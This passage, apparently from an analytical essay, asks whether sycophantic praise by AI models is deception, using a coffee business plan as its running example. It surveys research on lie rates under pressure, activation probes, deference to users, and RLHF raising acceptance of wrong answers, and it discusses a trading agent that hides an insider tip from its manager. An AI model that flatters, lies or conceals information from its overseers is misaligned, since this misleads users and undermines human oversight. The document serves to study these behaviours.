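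Accuracy means the probe's readings are mostly right on questions the model ought to know the answer to. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a pattern that is usually wrong can't do that. Researchers can't apply this standard directly to the coffee plan because the business hasn't opened yet. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims about future events for that reason. Researchers would have to test the probe on settled questions that matter to a business plan, such as whether it includes the cost of finding customers.

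A probe's high accuracy can also be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. If the probe gives a 20% chance that the coffee business will succeed, it should give about an 80% chance that it won't, and rewording the question shouldn't change the figure. A combined claim such as "the business will succeed and coffee prices will fall" should get no more than 20%. Researchers can check all this without knowing how the business will turn out.

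But a pattern can be coherent without being the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe. With sycophancy, the obvious danger is mistaking a pattern that tracks what the user believes for the model's own belief. Such a pattern would be coherent, and would also look accurate if most users in the test were right. Researchers therefore need plenty of examples in which the user is wrong.

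Uniformity means that the same probe works across subjects. A pattern that identifies true sums but fails on the locations of cities is not a general record of what the model takes to be true. Uniformity matters for the coffee plan because researchers have to test the probe on settled facts and then trust it on a judgement, which is safer if the probe has already worked on many subjects.

The model uses the pattern if it draws on it when deciding what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the pattern, for example by shifting it from "weak" toward "good". If the model then forecasts higher sales, the pattern is acting as a rating. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use.

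Under the use standard, the rating has to guide something, such as a sales forecast or an answer to a stranger's question about the plan, but it needn't guide every reply. In Case 2, the rating has no influence on the compliment. Applying the standard to the compliment alone would imply that the assistant had no rating at all, which would make Case 2 impossible by definition.

### Asking with and without the user's opinion

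For the coffee plan, the test would go like this:

1. Ask under a neutral prompt. The researchers paste in the plan without mentioning whose it is or how anyone feels about it, and ask how likely the business is to be profitable within two years. They repeat the question in fresh conversations and in different words.
2. Ask again with the user's opinion added. The plan and the question stay the same, but the writer now mentions that she is about to resign and has never been so excited about anything.
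3. Compare the answers. If the model gives 20% in the first step and 75% in the second, the user's message made the difference.
4. Look at the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. The researchers use a probe that has met the four standards, and read the rating as the model writes its praise.

The four cases predict different results.

| | Rating under the neutral prompt | Rating in the activations during the praise |
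|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Weak | Weak |
| Case 2 | Weak | Weak |
| Case 3 | Weak | Good |
| Case 4 | None that depends on the plan | No pattern that meets the standards |

The fourth step is needed because a jump from 20% to 75% could mean either that the model changed its rating or that it changed only its answer. Cases 1 and 2 predict the same results throughout because they differ only in why the assistant praises the plan.

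A steady answer under the neutral prompt doesn't rule out Case 4. A model might give every small business the same 20% because people often write that most of them fail. The researchers should therefore also submit a corrected version of the plan, with realistic sign-up numbers and an advertising budget, and check whether the figure rises.

They can also improve the second step by trying the opposite opinion, as Plutarch advised for testing a friend. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, did this with a small Llama model on 25 topics. The model seems to have had a stable preference for books over movies. It agreed 90% of the time when a user said books are better, which on its own would look like sycophancy, but it disagreed about as often when a user said movies are better. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with the user an average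 of 93.2% of the time, whichever side the user took.

### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

An assistant that calls the weak coffee plan excellent may be honestly reporting a mistaken judgment, or it may be lying after correctly judging the plan weak. A test that only compares replies with the facts can't distinguish between these faults.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this distinction with 1,500 examples. Each concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful. They then ask about the same claim three times under neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions if the claim is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief about the claim. If they are consistent and the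 statement made under pressure contradicts them, that statement counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answers with the facts.

Of the ten models whose lie rates the researchers list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. But the two correlations are a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model will be more honest.

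The results support the belief condition for some false statements, though few of them resemble flattery. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Ren and colleagues excluded matters of opinion and any prompt that might change the model's belief by offering new evidence. The coffee plan would be excluded on both grounds, because its quality is partly a matter of judgement and the user's enthusiasm might change the rating. They did not check each model's intention, but chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

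As a further check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statement was true. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This check would be less reliable for sycophancy, because a user who asks "Was that your honest opinion?" sounds doubtful, and a sycophantic model may go along with her doubt as it did with her excitement.

### How agreement and praise separate inside a model

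In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues set a stricter test of whether a model knows an answer. Under a neutral prompt, the model had to make the correct answer at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely one and answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts. If a model passes this test for 18 − 12 and then agrees with a user that the answer is 5, its wrong answer can't be explained by ignorance.

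The researchers then looked for the difference between agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations in exchanges that showed it and subtracted the average in exchanges that didn't. The result is a direction for each behaviour. They could then measure how similar two directions were, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. Their similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, before rising somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 to both at every layer. Strengthening the direction for false agreement increased false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, and changed the other behaviours by at most 1.0 point.

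These results count against Case 3 for simple facts. If the user's claim had replaced the model's own answer, the model would treat "18 − 12 is 5" as true, and agreeing with it should look much the same internally as agreeing with a true claim. Instead, the late layers differ between the two cases, which suggests that the correct answer is still available when the reply contradicts it.

This evidence is limited because the exchanges came from templates, and without intervention the model almost never agreed with a false claim on these easy questions. The directions may therefore reflect how the model processes a sycophantic reply it is given, which could differ from what happens when it produces one itself. On harder questions about common misconceptions, the model agreed with users' misinformation 49.8% of the time. However, the researchers hadn't checked whether it could answer those questions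 correctly, and strengthening the direction raised the figure only to 52.7%.

Buchan gives another reason for caution. His Llama model also had distinct patterns for sycophantic and factual agreement, but strengthening a direction for disagreement reduced both kinds of agreement. From similar starting rates, agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to read a distinction in a model's activations but not use it to control the model. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, a readable pattern still has to meet their use criterion.

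The experiments provide much less evidence about praise. There is no correct amount of praise, so Vennemeyer and colleagues introduced their users as mathematics professors at the California Institute of Technology, which made it clearly excessive to call them "brilliant" for subtracting 12 from 18. But this doesn't show how the model rated the professor's remark, which the researchers did not measure. A model could have a distinct pattern for praise in any of the four cases.

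### When the user's remark changes the model's estimate

Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Canberra, and the user replies, "I think it's Sydney." Her reply is a little evidence for Sydney. If the model then switches to Sydney, it may be trying to please her, or it may be giving her reply too much weight as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues favour the second explanation for many factual errors. They use "in-context updating" to mean revising an answer in response to information in the conversation.

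Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model, they used multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. All four models also adopted wrong answers from sources other than the user, and credible sources such as experts influenced them far more than the user did. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

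The researchers also told the models either that the user would see their answers or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they said the score depended on being correct. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. If the models had kept their original view and only hidden it from the user, they should have given more correct answers when only the grader would see them. This is evidence against the factual version of Case 1. It is weaker evidence against Case 2, because the user's claim could trigger a trained habit regardless of who reads the answer.

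Models that resisted users also tended to resist good advice. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source offered the correct one, so resisting often meant keeping a wrong answer. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user lowered both rates.

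To test whether sycophancy and updating from reliable sources share a mechanism, the researchers studied two smaller open models. They found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, about one in ten million of those they could have chosen, and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed. A separate search for weights that supported updating from reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with new examples found 70% to 85% of them, so the overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but far from complete.

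These experiments make Case 3 a serious possibility for factual questions, but they don't prove it. Shapira and colleagues accept that they can't directly show what a model "thinks" beyond what it writes. A model could also repeat a textbook's claim without changing its own estimate, in which case the shared weights would support repetition rather than belief. Unsupported claims also influenced the models more when they came from the user than from a neutral third party, a difference that the strength of the evidence doesn't explain.

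The results of Shapira and colleagues are easier to reconcile with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues than they first appear. Vennemeyer and colleagues required the model to prefer the correct answer by a wide margin and give it reliably. Shapira and colleagues only required the correct answer to rank first, so a model that slightly preferred B to C could pass. A user's remark that C is right might then be enough to make the model choose C. It should take far more to change a strong preference, such as for 6 over 5 as the answer to 18 − 12.

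### How much a user's enthusiasm should count

A model can update too much only if there is a right amount to update. Bayes' rule gives that amount from how likely a claim was at the start and how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule to measure sycophancy in tasks where no correct answer is available: predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture.

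The rule can also be applied to the coffee plan. Let S be the claim that the business will be profitable within two years, and E the fact that its founder is very excited. Then

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × (1 − P(S))]

Suppose the model gives the plan a 20% chance under a neutral prompt, so P(S) is 0.2. Nearly everyone who starts a business is excited about it, so suppose that 90% of founders who succeed are very excited, and 75% of those who fail. The chance of success given her excitement is then

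(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.78 ≈ 0.23

Her enthusiasm justifies raising the estimate from 20% to 23%. If the model gives 75% after reading her message, its estimate is 52 points too high. To justify 75%, great excitement would have to be 12 times as common among founders who succeed as among those who fail, instead of 1.2 times.

The model might overreact to anyone's excitement, so part of the excess might have nothing to do with pleasing her. Atwell and colleagues control for this with three prompts. One gives no outside opinion, one attributes an opinion to an unnamed third party, and one attributes it to the user. Suppose the model gives the plan a 40% chance when an unnamed person is excited about it, and that this person's excitement is as strong evidence as hers.

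| Part of the rise from 20% to 75% | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Justified by the excitement | 3 |
| Overreaction to anyone's excitement | 17 |
| Added because the excitement is the user's | 35 |

Atwell and colleagues found robust shifts toward the user's opinion across several models and all three tasks. Most models that tended to update too much moved significantly further from Bayes' rule when the user gave an opinion. A model that updates too little can end up closer to the right figure, but only because the two errors partly cancel. Training models to follow Bayes' rule reduced both the sycophantic shifts and the errors.

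The method takes the likelihoods from the model, so it tests only whether the model's figures are consistent with each other. If those figures implied that excited founders almost always succeed, the model could give the coffee plan 75% and still satisfy the rule. The user may also have better evidence than her mood. If she had written that 300 neighbours had already paid a deposit, a large rise in the model's estimate would be reasonable. A control that replaced her with an unnamed stranger should then mention the deposits too.

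Atwell and colleagues use "belief" only for the probability a model gives when asked, and make no claim about its internal states. Their results are therefore consistent with both Case 3, in which the user's opinion changes the model's rating, and a model that keeps its rating but reports a number the user would like better. Researchers could distinguish the two only by examining the model's activations.

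### The model's view or a character's

Even a probe that met all four standards might be detecting the belief of a character the model was playing. Berger and Dung, who raise this problem, also complain that the role-play hypothesis is often too vague to test, because it fits whether the assistant lies (it is playing a liar) or tells the truth (it is playing someone honest). They want defenders of the hypothesis to specify in advance which characters the model will play in which situations, and what result would count against the hypothesis.

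One test Berger and Dung propose is to change the character a model plays and see whether the internal pattern changes. They cite a 2026 experiment by Gilg with a probe that seemed to track how much a model liked a task. When the model played its usual assistant, the reading was high for mathematics and low for writing a fraudulent email, but the email reading was high when the model played an evil character. Lampinen and colleagues found that a pattern tracking whether claims are true also varied with the character. Berger and Dung say that if every pattern that might be a belief varies this way, that supports the view that models only simulate characters with beliefs. A pattern that stayed fixed would count against the view that everything a model does is role play.

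For the coffee plan, researchers could have the model answer as the usual assistant, as a cautious bank manager and as the user's best friend. If the internal rating stayed weak even when the best friend praised the plan highly, the model would have a view of the plan that didn't depend on the character it was playing. If each character had a different rating, it would be hard to identify any of them as the model's own.

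A neutral prompt doesn't avoid this problem. Developers train models to answer as the assistant, so a neutral prompt most likely elicits the assistant's rating, but the user's message may then bring out a different character. Berger and Dung report that Lu and colleagues found an internal marker of the assistant character. Models tended to stay in that character when they helped with code or writing, but to drift out of it in emotional or philosophical conversations. A woman's excitement about leaving her job might therefore bring out a character that thinks every plan is wonderful. That would look like Case 3, even though the assistant's view had not changed. Researchers could check for this by measuring Lu and colleagues' marker alongside the rating.

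Role play is a greater problem for MASK than for most tests of sycophancy. Smith and colleagues object that deception studies often use scenarios a model could recognise as fiction. Berger and Dung mention a scenario from Ren and colleagues' work in which the model plays a political campaigner phoning a voter. Ren and colleagues left out obviously fictional settings, but the model is still playing a part in this one. By contrast, someone who asks about her own business plan is usually talking to the assistant in its normal role. If quasi-beliefs are enough for the strict definition, the relevant quasi-belief is what the assistant in that role takes to be true when it answers her.

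### Which cases the evidence supports

The table extends the four cases from praise to other kinds of sycophancy. Case 3, for example, covers any reply that is sincere because the user's opinion changed the model's own view.

| Kind of sycophancy | Best-supported cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a false claim about a simple fact | Case 1 or Case 2 | Moderate, because the exchanges came from templates |
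| Giving up a correct answer to a harder question | Case 3, with Case 2 still possible | Moderate |
| Agreement about forecasts and moral questions | Case 3 fits, but so do the others | Weak, because it rests on stated probabilities |
| Agreement about matters of taste | Case 4 | Weak, because a model could hide a preference |
| Praise for the user's work | None in particular | Very little direct evidence |

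The last row covers the business plan, and results from the other rows don't carry over to it easily. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that factual agreement shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback or with approval of people's conduct. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop is perhaps a closer comparison, because the assistant's beliefs about products stayed fairly accurate while it made claims that contradicted those beliefs. But those beliefs were about whether a product has a feature, and a model's view of a business plan may be less definite.

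The answer may also differ from one plan to another. If a plan has an obvious mistake, such as monthly costs that exceed monthly income, a model may confidently rate it weak, and a user's excitement should hardly change that rating. Praise for such a plan would probably belong to Case 1 or Case 2. If the plan is borderline, the same excitement could raise the rating from doubtful to good, and the same assistant's praise would then be sincere.

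## Checking why the model agreed

Suppose researchers have shown that an assistant rates the coffee plan as weak, both under a neutral prompt and while it writes its praise. Two explanations for the praise remain. In Case 1, the assistant praises the plan so that the user will think it is good. In Case 2, her excited message triggers the praise through a trained habit. Only Case 1 is deception in the strict sense, so whether the praise is deceptive depends on the intent condition.

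People can't see each other's intentions either, and they often infer them by considering what someone would have done in other circumstances. If a man visits his rich aunt every Sunday and stops once she signs a will in his favour, his relatives will probably suspect that he visited for the inheritance. Researchers can reason about an AI system in the same way without assuming it has a human mind.

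### Whether another reply would have served as well

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a definition. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming to him anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition separates the two outcomes much as Bratman separates his two bombers. It also counts the necessary steps of a plan as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because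 it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

In the coffee plan example, suppose the assistant chooses the reply that will get the highest approval from the user, on a scale from 0 to 10. It can praise the plan, which makes her believe the plan is good, or write a frank reply, which doesn't. Praise gets 9 and frankness gets 3. Her approval might depend on what she believes, so that she gives 9 whenever she ends up believing in her plan and 3 otherwise. Or it might depend on the wording, so that she gives 9 to any reply with warm praise in it, whatever she believes afterwards.

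| | Approval depends on her belief | Approval depends on the words |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 9 | 9 |
| Frank reply | 3 | 3 |
| Frank reply, if she were certain to believe in the plan anyway | 9 | 3 |
| Did the assistant intend her to believe it? | Yes | No |

Both assistants praise the plan to win her approval, and both leave her with the same false belief. In the first column, a frank reply would win just as much approval if she were certain to hold that belief anyway, so the assistant praised the plan in order to produce the belief. In the second column, guaranteeing the belief would not help a frank reply win approval, because the reply would still lack the words she rewards. An assistant that wants to please therefore intends to mislead when its praise pleases the user because the user believes it.

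Real approval probably depends on both the user's belief in her plan and the warmth of the message. Suppose she gives any reply 3 points, adds 4 if she believes in her plan, and adds 2 if she enjoys the warmth. Praise earns 9 points, but a frank reply with the belief guaranteed earns only 7, so by the simple test the assistant didn't intend the belief. That seems wrong, since the belief supplied 4 of the 6 points the assistant gained by praising her.

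Ward and colleagues refine the definition for such cases. Their example is a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't give for any one of these alone. She intends all three, because together they are her reason for giving and none is superfluous. She doesn't intend the charity's newsletter, which also comes with the donation. In the same way, the assistant intended both the belief and the warm feeling, because guaranteeing both brings the frank reply up to 9 and leaving out either brings it back below 9.

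The user's resignation is more like the newsletter. Her approval doesn't depend on whether she resigns on Friday, so guaranteeing her resignation wouldn't make a frank reply any better for the assistant. So even in Case 1, the assistant may intend her false belief without intending the harm it will cause her.

Deception in the strict sense also requires the belief condition. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) combines intention with a looser version of this condition, similar to Carson's, which requires only that the speaker doesn't believe the claim.

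### Fixing the outcome and watching the reply

The calculation above assumes we know what the assistant values and what it expects its replies to do, but nobody can look these up for a language model. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues therefore add a version of the test that uses only behaviour. They fix the outcome in advance and see whether the system does something different. If it does, it intended the outcome.

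They apply it to a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the aim is to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. So it hadn't been running to get the coin, even though its training had rewarded getting it. A second program, trained with coins in many places, did change course to collect them.

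CoinRun is a reason not to infer a model's aims from its training. Even if we knew that raters had rewarded praise only when they believed it, as in the first column of the table, the model might have learned either to convince people (Case 1) or merely to praise when someone sounds excited (Case 2). Both would have earned the same reward, because excited messages, praise and convinced raters would have occurred together in training, just as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

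Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. Posing as someone who thought he was having a heart attack, they asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4's answer was to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, the answer changed to yes, provided he wasn't allergic. According to the test, GPT-4 gave the first answer to get him an ambulance. In another trial, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped if the user mentioned a banana, and continued if the user mentioned an apple.

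The test can also give a false result. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Because its behaviour changed, the test, naively applied, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. A sentence added to fix one fact can also give the model other information, and any test of sycophancy that changes the prompt has to guard against this.

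A negative result is ambiguous too. Once the user's belief is guaranteed, the frank reply is only as good for the assistant as praise, so an assistant that had intended the belief might keep praising because it has no reason to switch. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches the original definition only for an agent that always makes the best choice, whatever changes, and drops an option once it has no advantage. The test would be more informative for a real assistant if something else favoured frankness. For example, with one extra point for accuracy, the frank reply in the first column would earn 10 once the belief was guaranteed, which would give the assistant a reason to switch.

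The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating off when the room is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the model of a rational agent. Someone who thinks intention requires more will want to know what happens inside the system.

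### Reflex and strategy

Researchers who study animals have long had to distinguish trained tricks from cunning. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from that field, with three levels for AI systems:

- Passive deception comes from what a thing is, like the stick insect's twig-shaped body. The insect can't stop doing it.
- Conditioned deception, as in Case 2 or the opossum's feigned death, is an inborn or learned response to a cue.
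- Tactical deception happens because of its effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because she thinks her opponent will fold, and would play differently if she thought he wouldn't.

Conditioned and tactical deception can look identical. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when let out. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably following a habit.

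This is compatible with Bratman's account, in which trying again after a failure is a mark of intention, because someone who wants to convince a sceptic changes her methods. Suppose the woman with the coffee plan writes that her brother thinks the assistant praises everything. An assistant that wants her to believe the praise has a reason to try something else, perhaps a comparison with a successful rival or a small criticism to make the rest sound sincere. The habit would probably produce another "This is an excellent plan!"

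Smith and colleagues focus on tactical deception by AI systems that might try to escape their developers' control. They don't argue that sycophancy is harmless, but they leave it out because they think researchers can measure it from a model's replies and train against it, whereas a strategically deceptive system might work to defeat such efforts. This reason would be weaker if some sycophancy turned out to be tactical, because an assistant that adapts its praise to a user's suspicions might also adapt to a researcher's.

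Thormann's definition of strategic deception requires a belief-like state and a desire-like state that together cause behaviour that tends to bring about the desired thing if the belief is true. It must also be possible to change either state while keeping the other, and get different behaviour. Both states must exist because they have this effect, whether through design, training or some other selection process.

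A thermostat barely qualifies. Its temperature reading and its target can change separately, and the heating responds to both. A table doesn't, because it can do only one thing. An animal's alarm call probably doesn't either, if the same sight always produces the same call, because the call combines "there is a leopard" and "flee" in a single response.

On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone about a claim if it meets three conditions:

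1. Its behaviour causes the person to believe the claim, which is false, or keeps them from believing the truth.
2. It has a belief-like state that the claim is false.
3. It behaves this way because of a desire-like state that the person should believe the claim, together with a belief-like state that the behaviour will make them believe it.

The thermostat can't deceive anyone, because it has no states about what people believe. Case 1 meets all three conditions. Case 2 meets the first two but not the third, because the praise doesn't come from any state about what the user will believe. Thormann also describes a possibility closer to Case 3. Training a model to satisfy users might give it a belief-like state that falsely represents all their ideas as brilliant, and its praise would then fail the second condition.

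In Thormann's view, sycophancy could count as deception if the model adjusted it flexibly to what each user is disposed to believe. This requires more than adjusting it to what each user would like to hear. An assistant that praises the plan to an excited user and doubts it to a worried one is following their wishes, as Plutarch's flatterer does. But two users might be equally excited about the same weak plan, though one is an accountant and the other has never seen a balance sheet. If the assistant gives the accountant selective figures and tells the other user that customers will love the labels, it is adjusting to what would convince each of them.

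Even that could be a collection of habits, because text from accountants is usually followed by figures. Smith and colleagues mention a model that summarised each loan application before evaluating it. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, and the model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities in more critical language. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, but it might equally have acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries for those applicants. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

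Thormann argues that a system with no states about other people's beliefs could adjust flexibly and systematically only by a huge coincidence. The argument is stronger when the model also adjusts in situations unlike those in training, because it could hardly have learned a separate habit for each of them.

### What raters rewarded

Evidence about training can't settle what a model aims at, but it can show which habits or aims training would have encouraged. The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on tasks that included giving feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The assistants were more positive when users said they had written the text or liked it, and more negative when users said they disliked it. This is similar to the business-plan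 case because the text stayed the same.

To test whether human preferences could explain the model's agreement, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from comparison data collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then used these labels to predict which reply people had preferred, and was right in 71.3% of new cases. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the raters' preference for agreement was modest and one of several.

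Later work has narrowed the finding. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that raters may prefer agreement because the user is right. The researchers used a language model to grade how strongly each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. The figures below give the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

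| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they like agreement in general. They add that a model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to associate agreement with reward, and then agree with wrong claims too. Such agreement would be a habit rather than an aim, as in Case 2.

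The last row is consistent with a more troubling possibility, that praise and agreement win votes partly because people believe them. The figure is much larger for Chatbot Arena, where real users compare answers to their own messages, than for Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. A user with a mistaken view of her own quarrel can be misled by a reply that takes her side, while a crowdworker playing her part has less at stake. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and neither records why people voted as they did.

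Developers also use language models as judges, with written criteria in place of human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small Llama model using criteria that either emphasised these values or played them down. After 1,000 steps, the emphasised criteria had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Such a judge can give a high score without any user believing anything, so this training is more like the second column of the approval table, where the reward depends on the words.

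Their last experiment bears on whether models tailor their agreement to the user. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. At least part of this increase seems to be a response to the personal tone of the context, because an earlier conversation with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text with nothing personal in it lowered it slightly. Models may also use what they know about a person to work out what would convince her, but that would not easily explain the effect of someone else's chat history, which is a poor guide to what this user will believe.

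Training a model on human approval can also make it more convincing without making it more accurate. In experiments for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly solved programming problems or answered questions about long passages. After preference training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people's rate of accepting its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

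A model that aimed to convince its judges would produce this result, but so would training that reinforced whatever people accepted, even if the model had no such aim. The paper calls the effect "unintended", meaning that developers didn't intend it, which leaves the model's own reasons open. It also reports that a probing method for detecting deliberately planted deception didn't work on these models. Perhaps the models contained nothing like the planted deception, or perhaps the method could detect only the kind its designers had built. The errors concerned reading and programming, so the results show how approval can reward persuasive mistakes in general, and it probably rewards agreement and praise in the same way.

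### Four mistaken inferences

Some researchers infer intention from a consistent pattern of errors. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly names Intel as the maker of the first commercial microprocessor, but answers AMD whenever the user mentions being a loyal AMD customer. They label this deception, with a high degree of "deceptive intention". This was an illustration, and their experiments used logic puzzles about who could contact whom. The example describes sycophancy well, but the label goes too far. The consistent switch to AMD shows only that the user's loyalty affects the answer, which is true in both Case 1 and Case 2. It is also true in Case 3 if the remark changes the model's own view.

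In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) makes a similar objection to the logic puzzles, where lopsided errors could come from the limits of a model's ability. He identifies four mistakes researchers make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from a misleading reply. The right-hand column applies them to the coffee plan.

| Name | Mistaken inference | In the business-plan case |
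|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A later report proves an earlier choice or reason | Asked afterwards why it praised the plan, the assistant writes that it wanted to give her confidence |
| Selection misattribution | A false reply proves that the model preferred it | The model gave a frank reply a higher probability, but a random draw produced the compliment |
| Utility misattribution | A preference for a false reply proves that misleading someone was the reason for it | The model prefers praise because excitement sets it off |
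| Emergence misattribution | Deceptive behaviour proves that the model came up with the strategy | The model learned from sales scripts how to reassure a doubtful customer |

He tested each of them on two models whose weights are public, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For deferred commitment, he told the models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten. The models could not have settled on a particular choice earlier, because every run was identical up to that point. When he put a secret choice in the instructions, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. A model may likewise compose an explanation of its own compliment only when the user asks, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the model gave the compliment.

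A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software usually picks one partly at random. To test the effect of this selection, one researcher showed models a log of equipment faults and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the settings allowed the wrong answer, the software picked it about one time in five, even when the model had given the right answer a higher probability. A single flattering reply is therefore weak evidence that the model gave that answer the highest probability. Researchers should read the probabilities directly or ask the same question many times.

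The utility experiment is the most useful for the intent condition. It reuses a scenario in which a trading system called Alpha buys shares after a tip about a secret merger. Its manager, Amy, later asks whether Alpha received any non-public information before the announcement. Amy knows only what Alpha reports in one version and already knows about the tip in the other. Alpha's answer doesn't affect the profits in either version. Shkolnikov measured the probability of the answer that hid the tip as a share of the total for both possible answers.

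That share was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when Amy didn't already know. A habit of denying things would not have depended on what she knew. So whether an answer can mislead its recipient seems to sometimes affect which answer a model prefers.

This result calls for caution because the wording of the question evidently mattered a great deal. The differences were 59 and 25 points when "no" was the concealing answer, but only 8 points and 1 point when "yes" was. Also, as with the explosives, the sentence saying that Amy knows about the tip mentions the tip again, and that alone might make the truthful answer more likely. A follow-up on how to word Amy's belief was inconclusive.

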